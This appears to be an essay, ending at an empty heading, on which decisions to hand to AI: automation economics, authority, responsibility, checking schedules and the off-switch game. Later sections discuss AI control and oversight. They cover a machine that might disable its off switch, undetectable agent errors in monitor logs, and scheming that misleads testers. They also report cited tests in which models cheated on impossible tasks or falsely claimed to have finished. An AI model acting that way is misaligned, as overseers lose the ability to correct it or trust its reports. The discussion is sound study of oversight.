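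In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare giving a worker a better vacuum cleaner with building a robot that cleans rooms without a worker. Every room still needs a person in it if workers only get better vacuum cleaners, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same logic applies to virtually every job.

Barnett and colleagues also think competition makes the outcome inevitable, because a country that refuses AI will fall far behind the rest. They argue that inventions arrive when the necessary technology exists, regardless of who is working on them. For example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminum in 1886. They explain an apparent counterexample, governments' heavy restriction of nuclear power, by noting that it had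 good substitutes such as coal and gas, whereas nuclear weapons had none and spread despite efforts to stop them.

Their third argument is that delay would do harm, because they expect full automation to bring cures that could greatly extend the lives of people alive today. In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (2025), they argue that the main obstacle to such cures is a global economy too small to support them, so automating ordinary work would also help the sick. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that most people who ever lived are dead and that the rest will die within decades unless something changes.

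In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive, but they expect most people to prosper through investments and government payments. Their model is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and the small citizen minority receives generous benefits. They concede that people with almost no capital might starve, but consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies.

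The claim of inevitability has drawn the most criticism. Drago's *Technocalvinism* argues that people can steer which technologies come first. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the argument leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together on purpose. In July 2026 hundreds of economists signed an open letter calling for institutions that steer AI toward complementing people, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Economists warn of AI's impacts on economy, jobs*. These replies show that the future may be open, but a firm or country that automates first would still have an advantage.

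Even if firms cannot resist that advantage, they may still keep a few people. One inspector who looks at 10 of the thousand rooms adds little to the cost. Competition therefore better explains why firms would use very few people than why they would use none. A preliminary study, *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), finds that past automation helped mainly by replacing slowly improving workers with rapidly improving machines. That supports the founders' reason for wanting people out of the process. But the study also finds that slowly improving tasks hold back growth, so the benefits may take longer to arrive than Mechanize's founders hope.

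The argument against delay depends on how dangerous the machines are. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, prefers to count benefits to the billions of people now alive rather than effects over billions of years. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. Reducing the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Even by Barnett's standard, then, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom also counts only living people, and according to a reader's summary, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, he finds that a pause could be useful in a fairly wide range of scenarios but should probably be short.

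Automating all work is also different from handing all decisions to machines. Migrant workers do most of the work in Qatar, but they don't set the country's goals. People could likewise stop working and still set the goals that machines pursue, provided they kept the power to do so.

### Who chooses the outcome

The main objection to this view is that every such comparison scores the machine on an outcome that somebody chose. In the study of graduate students, somebody defined a good student as one whom professors rated highly. New York's lawmakers decided that missed court dates should determine who went to jail. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges may care about other things, which is why they also examined violent crime and racial disparities. But in their simulation, the city could have about a quarter less crime, about two fifths fewer people in jail, or some mixture of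 the two. Choosing among these requires someone to decide how many nights in jail are worth imposing to prevent one missed court date, which prediction cannot settle.

A defender of the view can answer that people don't need to agree on this before they use the model. If the model can reduce crime without more jailing, and reduce jailing without more crime, people with different priorities can all prefer it to the judges. This is a good answer for outcomes that courts record.

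This view is less convincing where no record could show that the weights given to different factors are right. Dawes discusses how equal weights helped to decide which bullet the Denver police should use. Experts could estimate how well each bullet would stop an attacker, how badly it would wound him and how much it would endanger bystanders, but no later measurement could show that these three things should count equally.

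The more ambitious reply is that machines can learn what people want. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assumed in 2019 that AI could not work out a person's payoffs, but in simple cases it takes only arithmetic. In their card fraud example, the bank used L and C to set its threshold for declining payments. The calculation also works in reverse. If clerks in practice decline payments above some threshold p*, the cost they implicitly put on refusing an honest customer is

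C = p* × L / (1 − p*).

With a fraud loss L of $500 and a threshold of 20%, that comes to $125. An average over many clerks may be a better guide to the bank's priorities than any one clerk's opinion, because it removes some of the noise.

It doesn't correct for what all the clerks overlook. If none of them thought about the customer who needs her medicine that evening, the value of C that the machine learns will leave her out too. Training data can also record people's answers to the wrong question. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) distinguishes systems that predict facts from systems that predict how people would judge those facts, and notes that courts use factual predictions in bail and sentencing decisions. In its experiments, people asked only whether a feature was present, such as an aggressive-looking dog, flagged more cases than people asked whether the dog broke a rule. A model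 trained on the factual answers would therefore be stricter than the people it was supposed to imitate.

A machine might also improve people's goals. It could point out that a court treats a missed appointment as ten times worse in one case than in another, or show a city council the likely consequences of a policy before the vote. Somebody still needs a standard for judging whether the revised goal is better, and somebody has to choose that standard too. People face the same difficulty when they revise their own priorities, so the objection doesn't prove that people choose outcomes better than machines would. But a machine's record of accurate predictions doesn't settle who should choose the outcomes.

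## The view that some decisions should stay human even if machines make them better

Weizenbaum, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to believe that some tasks should be left to people after he wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist in a patient's first interview. Angus writes in *Wisdom and Machines* (1979) that Weizenbaum thought ELIZA solved a limited problem, but many people thought it had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language. Others treated the program as if it had empathy. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote in a review that this reaction moved Weizenbaum to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

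In a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes, Weizenbaum accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments but insists that "they ought not be given such tasks". Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes a similar claim of his, which he meant to hold no matter how intelligent machines become.

According to Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum separated deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, so somebody can eventually program it. Choosing comes from judgment, which includes factors such as emotion that can't be calculated. In the summary, his second reason for keeping some decisions human is that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. If the lack of compassion matters because it leads to worse decisions, a computer that decided better would answer the objection. Weizenbaum's more distinctive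 claim is that handing over certain decisions would be wrong even if the computer decided them better. Philosophers and legal scholars have since offered at least four arguments for that claim, each of which applies to a different kind of decision.

### Authority

Suppose a city council must either close a hospital or raise taxes. A program forecasts the effects of both better than any councilor, and it also predicts correctly which result most residents would prefer. The council would be foolish to ignore it. But the decision will bind residents who disagree, and those residents have a reason to accept it because the council gets its power from them. The program's accuracy doesn't give them that reason, just as being right about the best tax rate doesn't entitle an economist to collect the tax.

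The political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being entitled to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". In *Power and AI* (2022), Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies the power of algorithms, makes a related distinction between what power is used for, how it is exercised, and who holds it. A company's ranking system might promote good articles by a fair procedure, and people could still object that nobody gave the company the right to decide what a whole country reads.

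One objection is that people could give a machine that right. Voters don't elect tax inspectors or most judges, who have authority because elected people appointed them. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2019) describes how this might work for the United States Supreme Court. The president and senators could give test cases to several programs and appoint the one whose opinions they liked best. The programs would differ in judicial philosophy, as human nominees do. Alternatively, voters could elect a panel of experts to choose. Volokh would replace each program about every three years, and he suggests staggered eighteen-year terms for the panel's members so that the court doesn't follow every swing in public mood. Voters would arguably have more control over such a court than over judges who serve for life.

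This objection succeeds against the broad claim that every official decision needs a human decision-maker, but not against the narrower claim that people must keep the authority to set the purpose of the work. In Volokh's scheme, people keep that authority when they delegate the work, because they still pick the evaluators, who apply their own standards and can dismiss the program after three years. Volokh notes his assumption that nobody has handed the political offices to AI as well. If programs also replaced the president, the senators and the panel, nobody could renew or withdraw the mandate.

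A majority might vote for that too, but the vote would bind people not yet born, who could not undo it. Constitutions also bind later generations, but those generations can amend them. The argument from authority therefore holds that humans should keep setting and revising common goals, and should keep the power to withdraw a mandate. They must also be able to use that power in practice. Volokh mentions that relying on AI judges might leave far fewer people who know the law. If voters had nobody to tell them whether the court was doing its job, they would find it hard to use their right to replace it.

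Volokh also concedes that people may not want to hand over disputes about their most important values, such as those over abortion or guns, however good the program's opinions are. He suggests that a council of people could review those cases, which would leave the program with perhaps 90% of a chief justice's work.

### Responsibility

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias starts from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for what they can foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither its maker nor its owner could have predicted. Neither then meets the usual conditions for blame, and blaming the machine would not make sense.

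In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the aircraft would sometimes choose unexpected targets, or to blame the commanding officer, who did not choose these targets. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

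Lawyers can reply that the law assigns liability even when nobody decided the particular case. In many places, a dog's owner must pay for a bite she could not have foreseen. Air Canada was held liable for its chatbot's statement about a fare, although no employee had made it. A legislature could likewise require hospitals to pay for every mistake by a diagnostic program, whether or not a doctor had looked at the result.

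For many decisions that is enough. A customer whose bank wrongly refuses a card payment wants the payment to go through, and perhaps some compensation. The relatives of the soldiers in Sparrow's example may want somebody to explain the killing, admit that it was wrong and accept punishment for it. A payment from the defense budget provides none of this. The argument from responsibility is therefore strongest for acts that deserve blame, and it weakens the more fully money can repair the possible harm.

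Even in war, the responsibility gap may be narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggest. The officer chose to send the aircraft, and if she knew it might attack surrendering soldiers, she can be blamed for taking that risk, though perhaps not for the bombing itself. The human decision then comes earlier, when someone decides whether to use the machine, where, and within what limits. Adding a person to every later decision would not necessarily help. An officer who had to approve a hundred strikes an hour would be blamed for decisions she had little control over, which is the unfairness Sparrow objects to.

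Volokh denies that responsibility matters in itself. He values a judge's oath and sense of duty because they tend to produce fair and sound results, and he thinks people could do without them if a program produced better results. Weizenbaum feared that managers and doctors no longer feel responsible for what follows from a computer's decision, according to a review of his book reproduced in Fujita (2023). This concern partly fits Volokh's standard. If people who feel no responsibility also stop noticing mistakes, the results will get worse, which Volokh would have to take into account.

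### Judgment by a person

An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check that had flagged her in error. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and treats it as the most powerful illustration of why people want a human to decide. Governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of a right to a human decision, according to *The right to human decision*.

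On this view, when the state takes or withholds something important from a person, it owes her reasons, and those reasons should come from somebody who can grasp what the decision means to her. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, similarly hold that deciding about human beings involves special emotional and moral considerations. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), by the legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman, predicts that using AI to judge cases would tend to make the legal system harder to understand and more alienating.

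Volokh, who rejects the argument, describes a song that states it well. The Soviet songwriter Yuliy Kim wrote it in 1968 to honor the lawyers who defended critics of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The lawyer in the song looks at the judges, who have gray hair and families, and sees the same kind of people as himself. He thinks they ought to be ashamed not to understand others like them. Nobody could say this to a machine. But the judges had everything they needed to understand the defendants and still failed to.

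Huq doubts that the argument can support a general right. He says that facing a hurried official who may dislike you can be more humiliating than receiving an impersonal result. Another program may explain the decision better than an official could, and a person who hopes for mercy has no right to it. He suspects that the remaining objection might be little more than "an aesthetic preference" about how people deal with the state. He adds that officials often give no reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a program's designers have reasons for the data and goals they choose.

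He also doubts that more human review would help people like Taylor as a group. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals to a reviewer who decides 90% of cases correctly. She reverses 45 of the wrong refusals, but she also reverses 95 of the 950 correct ones, so errors rise from 50 to 100. In practice not everyone appeals, and Huq expects wealth and education to influence who does.

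The two errors are not equally bad, so counting them doesn't quite settle whether the review is worthwhile. It prevents 45 wrongful refusals but causes 95 wrongful grants, so it is worthwhile if refusing a home to someone who qualifies is more than about 2.1 times as bad as giving one to someone who doesn't. Huq would reply that an undeserved grant has a victim too, since it may use up help that another needy family would have received. He would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision and have officials audit the whole system instead of reopening single cases.

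Volokh would judge a decision-maker entirely by its output. In his test, a panel of experts rates opinions written by a program and by perhaps ten average judges, without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge. Volokh thinks people need judgments to be compassionate, whether or not the judge is, so anyone who cares about compassion can ask the panel to rate the opinions for it.

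Volokh's program would write the best opinion it could for each side and adopt the more persuasive one. A losing party might complain that the opinion doesn't report why the program reached its decision. Volokh replies that human judges often can't tell why they reached a decision either, and write a justification afterward. His program might respond better to criticism than some judges do. If the losing party refuted the program's argument on appeal, the winning side's opinion would become less persuasive, and the program would have to compare the two again. The weak point is that the panel's experts may find an unsound opinion persuasive, and a program selected for persuasiveness is good at causing that mistake.

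A plan in Nevada shows why this view requires more than a human signature. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that would analyze the evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits, recommend a result and draft the ruling, which a human referee would sign if she agreed. The tool would cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes, so in an eight-hour day a referee could go from fewer than three rulings to 96. Volokh would ask only whether the 96 rulings were good. Someone who believes that a claimant deserves reasons from a person who has understood her situation should object even if they all were, since five minutes is little time to understand it.

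The argument is most convincing where the decision assigns blame. Huq discusses a laptop whose screen is blue nine tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes it is blue right now, and so does a friend who walks past and sees it. Both may be correct, but only the friend's belief would have changed if the screen had been another color. Huq sees no objection to the state acting on beliefs like the owner's when it is only predicting something. When the state holds a person responsible for a past act, he accepts that evidence like the owner's has a defect. People who expect punishment because of their group, whatever they do, have less reason to obey the law.

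A machine can also examine evidence about the individual, so this doesn't by itself call for a human judge. But a guilty verdict also expresses a community's condemnation of what a person did. A program can deliver that message and may be right about the facts, but the condemnation has to come from people who actually hold that view, and it's doubtful that they can if none of them has considered the case. Decisions about tax refunds or parking permits carry no such message, and Huq's doubts seem right in those cases.

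### Authorship and understanding

De Gruyter's *What Artificial Intelligence Will Never Be Able to Achieve* describes a university dean who had to write a development plan for his faculty. Professors have strong opinions that take a long time to reconcile. The dean gave the job to ChatGPT and found that he could not have done better himself, in content or in style. The article objects that the faculty was also supposed to work out what it wanted to become. Professors who had argued over the goals for weeks would have regarded them as their own, and a better text could not make up for skipping that discussion.

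The same thought applies to a person's moral views. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realizes that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is reliable, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding includes being able to explain the reason in one's own words and to work out what follows in similar cases. Eleanor couldn't say whether it is also wrong to eat eggs. Hills thinks this matters because a good person does the right thing for the right reasons, and Eleanor would be giving up meat only because her friend said it was wrong.

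People have always relied on others in this way, though. They ask doctors, priests and older relatives what to do, and universities pay consultants to write their strategies. If an adviser is more reliable than the person asking, ignoring the advice means accepting more wrong decisions. A nurse, for example, might have to decide within a minute whether to break a patient's confidence. If she makes the right choice in 70% of such cases and an AI adviser makes it in 90%, following the adviser would cut her wrong decisions from 30 in 100 to 10. Ignoring it might preserve her moral understanding, but her patients would bear the consequences of the extra mistakes.

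That objection limits the argument but doesn't defeat it. Understanding gives people a reason to think for themselves, but that reason can be outweighed, especially when someone else would suffer from a mistake. It is strongest when the decision is about the person's own life. Someone who gave up all her own moral views and relied on an adviser would also have no way to tell a good adviser from a bad one. She can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but she needs some moral views of her own to judge whether an adviser has been right about moral questions.

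An AI system can also help people understand. It could have given Eleanor the strongest cases for and against eating meat, and the dean could have used ChatGPT's draft to start the discussion among his colleagues. By this argument, the only step that must stay human is the last one, in which the person whose life or conscience is at stake sees the reasons and makes up her mind. The argument does not entitle a professional to decide for her.

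### An operation at 84

In an example with invented numbers, an 84-year-old woman has a failing heart valve, and her hospital's software predicts results better than its cardiologists do. With an operation, she has a 12% chance of dying within a month, and if she survives she can expect five more years. Without it, she can expect two years of increasing breathlessness. The operation therefore offers 0.88 × 5 = 4.4 years on average, against 2. But her granddaughter will marry in two months, and the woman's chance of living to see the wedding is 97% without the operation and at most 88% with it. A good program would include questions about such things, and it might suggest operating after the wedding. It could also predict, from data on thousands of similar patients, what she will decide.

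Under the argument from authorship, the choice belongs to the patient. She may ask a program for a recommendation and follow it, as patients have long done with doctors they trust. But if the hospital booked her operation because the program correctly predicted she would agree, she would not have chosen anything. If she has advanced dementia and can't follow the question, her daughter has to guess what she would have wanted, and a program that had read forty years of her letters might guess better. The argument gives little guidance in this case, because neither the daughter nor the program is the patient.

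Authority then becomes more important. Somebody has to decide whose guess counts when a patient can't decide, and whether the public will pay for such operations at 84. These rules bind everyone, including people who think they are wrong, so people must be able to set and change them. A program could then apply the rules to each case without any loss of authority, as long as the people responsible can still see what it is doing and stop it.

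According to the argument from responsibility, a person should decide whether to rely on the software at all. If its makers trained it mostly on patients in their sixties, its estimate of 12% may be far too low for a woman of 84. Someone at the hospital must ask about this beforehand and answer for the result. That person doesn't have to be the surgeon, who is responsible for her own work.

No one judges the woman when she makes her own choice, so the argument for judgment by a person applies only if somebody refuses her. If the health service turns down the operation, it owes her an explanation, and on this view she should get it from someone who understands what two breathless years would be like. Huq would reply that she needs a correct decision more. According to De Gruyter's article, a friend who visits a hospital gives up part of a limited life to be there, while an app that sends encouraging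 messages every hour gives up nothing. For a similar reason, many patients would prefer to hear their chances from a person, even if a machine explained them more clearly.

None of the four arguments gives a reason to reserve the survival estimate for humans. If a program gives better recommendations than the cardiologist, they also give no reason to prefer her opinion about what would be best for the patient. They protect patients, citizens and defendants much more than the professionals who now decide for them.

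### What developers would hand over

Professionals have views of their own about which decisions they want to keep. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, surveyed software developers at Microsoft. They asked where the developers wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work, what they did not want it to handle, and why. They then placed 1,535 answers from 448 people on a scale of five levels:

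1. AI has no role.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
3. AI does the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts, and the developer can veto the result.
5. AI decides and acts on its own.

Three language models sorted the answers by fixed rules, and their results closely matched those of two researchers who sorted a sample. The highest acceptable level was 3 or lower in 74% of the answers, 4 in 10% and 5 in 16%. The typical answer was level 3 for writing code, testing it and running systems. It was level 2 for designing and planning software, and for a group of tasks that includes mentoring, learning and talking to clients. One developer wrote that mentoring "shouldn't be done by an AI", and another refused AI help with it because relationships are important.

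Concerns about responsibility and authorship both appear in these answers. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. One explained that approving code puts their name on it. Developers who identified more strongly with a task were less willing to let AI decide without their approval, while those who found a task more demanding were more willing. These effects are modest. For a developer with a 26% chance of accepting level 4 or 5, a one-standard-deviation increase in identification with the task would lower that chance to about 22%, and the same increase in demands would raise it to about 30%. All the factors that Choudhuri and colleagues measured together account for only about 7% of the variation in the levels that developers accepted, while lasting differences between individuals account for much more.

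The survey also covers a narrow group. Choudhuri and colleagues wrote to 8,000 developers at one company that promotes AI, and 448 gave usable answers. Even a perfect survey of all developers would not show which decisions ought to stay human. Developers with more experience of AI accepted more autonomy, so opinion may shift as experience spreads, although enthusiasts may simply have used the tools more. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the wider public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to demands for AI decisions. That change in opinion would not make the arguments about authority and blame any stronger or weaker.

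The reasons behind a preference also matter. A developer who hands decisions to a machine because they have too much to do has not concluded that the machine should make them. Enjoying a task is a good reason to keep it when only the developer's own working day is affected, but it matters little to a hospital that will run the code and wants as few faults in it as possible.

Preferences count for more when the people who hold them also have the right to decide. Huq reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes. It went back to letting people choose where to look, and they found such pipes far less often. Residents who knew this and still wanted people to choose were using their authority over their own city, and they and their neighbors would bear the consequences. Any who instead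 believed that people would find more of the pipes were mistaken about a fact, so their preference gave the city no reason to give up the program.

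## The view that delegation should wait until reliance can be justified

Someone can expect machines to decide almost everything well one day and still object to relying on them now. On this view, human judgment is a safeguard. A hospital should have a pharmacist check a program's prescriptions until it has another dependable way to tell which ones are wrong. Which decisions people should keep therefore depends on what they can check, and that changes as methods of checking improve.

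### Delegating only what someone can check

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) turn this idea into a rule they call "contract-first decomposition". A person or an AI system may delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, they must keep breaking the task down until each piece fits an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated software test.

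Suppose a hospital wants an agent to write next month's schedule for 60 nurses. No test can show that a schedule is good, but a program can confirm that no nurse works more than 48 hours a week and that every night shift includes someone with intensive care training. Fairness is harder to check. The hospital could turn it into a rule that nobody works more than two weekends, which a program can also check, but somebody has to decide that this is what fairness means. People then make the judgment at an earlier stage, as the bank did when it chose L and C in advance.

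Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to specify the values in highly subjective tasks, and their scheme reserves some work for people. They would also adjust the checks to the stakes. If an agent fails at something reversible, such as drafting an email, the system can pass the job to another agent. If it fails at something critical and irreversible, the system must stop or call a person. Short, predictable, low-stakes tasks can skip the checks, because checking them would take more effort than the tasks are worth.

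Engineers can apply the same idea very strictly. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) describes software that calculates what a robot's controller must guarantee, given what the whole robot must do and what its fixed parts already guarantee. A language model works from the resulting formulas. After a simulated run, a program scores the result by the same formulas and identifies the first one the robot violated. Even so, a requirement the engineers forgot to write down is missing from both the instructions and the score.

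Parts of a task can also pass their individual checks but fail together. The nurses' schedule could satisfy every rule and still put the four least experienced nurses on the same night. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about subjective work even with a precise rubric, and that some errors surface long after a task ends. They propose that agents put down a deposit, which they can lose if the client successfully challenges the result in time. Losing a deposit is a reasonable remedy if an agent delivers a bad logo, but a poor one if its work harms a patient.

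### What the anchor theorems prove

The proof by Li and colleagues that a monitor can't tell apart two runs with identical records also supports checking before relying. In one of their examples, a coding agent has to update service A, which it reaches through an alias, a name that the network translates into an address. If the alias leads to service B, the agent updates the wrong service, but its log is the same as if it had updated the right one. A program could catch the mistake by checking an authenticated identifier from the service.

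Li and colleagues also prove that no program can correctly determine, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. A system could run any given program in the background and change its goal if that program stops. A program that could determine whether each such system will keep its goal would therefore also solve the halting problem.

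The second theorem is a reason to check systems while they run. It isn't a reason to prefer human checkers, since nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem either. Machine checks can still be useful. A simulation can determine what one of these systems will do over a fixed number of steps, and the theorem doesn't apply to a checker that may return "unknown".

### How far apart the checks can be

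Li and colleagues give a rule for spacing the checks. Let p be a lower limit on the chance that a step is correct when all the steps before it were correct. Let τ be the chance of getting through a whole stretch without an error that the user insists on. A stretch of L steps is free of errors with a probability of at least p^L, so the longest acceptable stretch is

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The user decides what counts as a step. For a coding agent it might be one cycle of editing, testing and retrying, including any mistakes the agent fixes along the way. The formula gives these limits:

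| Reliability of each step (p) | Steps at τ = 0.5 | Steps at τ = 0.9 | Steps at τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 105 | 10 |

A more reliable agent can work much longer between checks. But the formula doesn't determine τ, which expresses how much risk is acceptable, and raising τ from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the best agent's unchecked stretch from 692 steps to 10. At τ = 0.99, an agent with 95% reliability can't take even one unchecked step.

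The rule also requires someone to have measured p on similar work. Suppose an agent has a reliability of 0.99 on routine changes but 0.95 on an unfamiliar database. A user who doesn't know the difference would let it take 68 steps on the database, and its chance of completing them without an error would be about 3%.

The checks also have to be reliable. For a task of 100 steps with p = 0.95 and a check at least every 13 steps, Li and colleagues calculate a risk of at most 3.8% that at least one check leaves an error in place, provided each check repairs 99% of the faulty stretches. If checks repaired only 80%, the limit would rise to about 56%. They also want a check before any serious irreversible action, whatever the spacing.

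### Where the checks need a person

Li and colleagues sort work into five tiers, according to the kind of oversight it needs.

| Tier | Examples | Main form of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Checking proofs, compiling code | Review of the specification and the checking program in advance |
| 2. Statistically auditable | Classifying content, recommending products | Regular audits of samples |
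| 3. Long and open-ended | Long agent tasks, autonomous driving | Spaced checks, automatic safeguards, and people for exceptions |
| 4. Goal-generating | Research agendas, policy goals | People or institutions set the goals, with AI as an adviser |
| 5. Accountability-terminal | Medical sign-off, court decisions | A human signature where the rules require one |

One job can fall into several tiers. Checking whether a coding agent's program compiles is tier 1, but releasing the program may require the signature of a legally responsible engineer, which is tier 5.

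The need for a human varies between the tiers because it rests on authority, not on the theorems. Li and colleagues accept that better instruments and clearer goals can move checks to the design stage, and that a weaker but trusted AI model can do part of the monitoring. They also point out that L* grows without limit as p approaches 1. Only the last two tiers require a person no matter how good the machine becomes, because people have the authority to set goals or because the rules require an accountable person to sign.

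### A machine that lets people stop it

Checking is of little use if the machine won't accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to accept it. The machine in the model is designed to seek the best outcome for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. The model assigns switching off a value of 0.

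Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

If the machine waits and the person is a perfect judge, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine can do better by leaving its off switch alone, even if nobody has programmed it to obey. If the human overseeing it judges perfectly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks its action could turn out well or badly.

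If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. The advantage of waiting shrinks from 6 to 0.2, and it disappears if asking has even a small downside or if the person is expected to mistakenly stop more than about 2% of good actions. Sometimes the machine should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Greater possible harm strengthens the case for asking. If the bad outcome were worth −500 instead of −20, acting would be worth 4.9 and waiting would still be worth 9.9, so the machine should ask even when it is 99% sure.

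The machine may also be overconfident. Suppose it estimates the chance of a good outcome at 0.99 when the true chance is 0.7, and asking the person first lowers the payoff by 0.5. By the machine's estimate, asking gains only 0.2 before that deduction, so it acts without asking. Acting is actually worth 1 on average, while asking would have been worth 6.5 after the deduction. The machine's objective is still to serve the person, but its overconfidence removes its reason to let her correct it.

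Designers can't solve this by making the machine doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine with too little confidence is ineffective, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their model the machine learns about the person's wishes only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

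People need their own evidence about whether an AI system's confidence is justified. If the system rates 1,000 actions as 99% likely to be welcome and 300 turn out to be unwelcome, it is badly overconfident. A company can collect this evidence for email drafts within days, but not for an action that happens only once or one whose harm appears years later.

### When to trust AI with safety research

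Such a record is especially hard to collect for alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two milestones. The first is an AI system that can safely do all of this research at least as well as top human experts. The second, which he calls "hand-off", comes when people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe and good. The first milestone can be reached without the second. People could review the work as it appears and intervene only when they find a problem, which wouldn't necessarily slow the research down.

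Carlsmith describes two ways to decide whether to trust research. A physicist can assess a string theory textbook by reading it. Someone who can't follow the physics can still consider how it was produced, including the authors' reputation and the peer review. As AI research becomes harder for people to judge directly, they will have to rely more on evidence about the system that produced it. One method is to train a system on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still grade. Success on those is some evidence that it will also do well on problems nobody can grade. The method fails if the system deliberately misleads its testers, so researchers would also have to detect or prevent such scheming.

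Some kinds of research are easier to assess directly than others. Sometimes researchers can measure whether a method has improved. In other work, as in biology or physics, they can run experiments and test predictions. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating both kinds. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as deciding whether an overall safety strategy makes sense, where people can only think and argue. Philosophers have worked this way for centuries and still disagree about most of the big questions.

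Carlsmith therefore proposes to automate experimental research first and use it to improve the methods for judging conceptual research. For example, researchers could hide a mistake in a philosophical argument, find people who overlook it, and test whether help from an AI system lets those people find it. He thinks this approach has a real chance of success but could fail in many ways.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, even about systems that aren't scheming. They worry mainly that because developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. They cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of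 attempts. Researchers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they wouldn't know that about an open research question.

Bowkis and colleagues also explain why sound pieces of research may not add up to a sound conclusion. Suppose ten papers indicate that the next AI system is safe, but all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. Ten more papers with the same assumption would not reduce that 10%. The DeepMind rule requires splitting the assessment into smaller questions, but some of these still require judgment, such as how relevant a particular experiment is. Splitting the assessment can help if each smaller question is easier to judge than the original, though Bowkis and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether that is true of alignment research.

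In most sciences, later work corrects mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, and the mistake did little harm before experiments and relativity theory corrected it. A mistaken safety assessment, however, could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before delegating alignment research to AI than before delegating a nurses' schedule. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wants a system that researchers trust more than themselves to do alignment research well.

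### Lessons from administrative law

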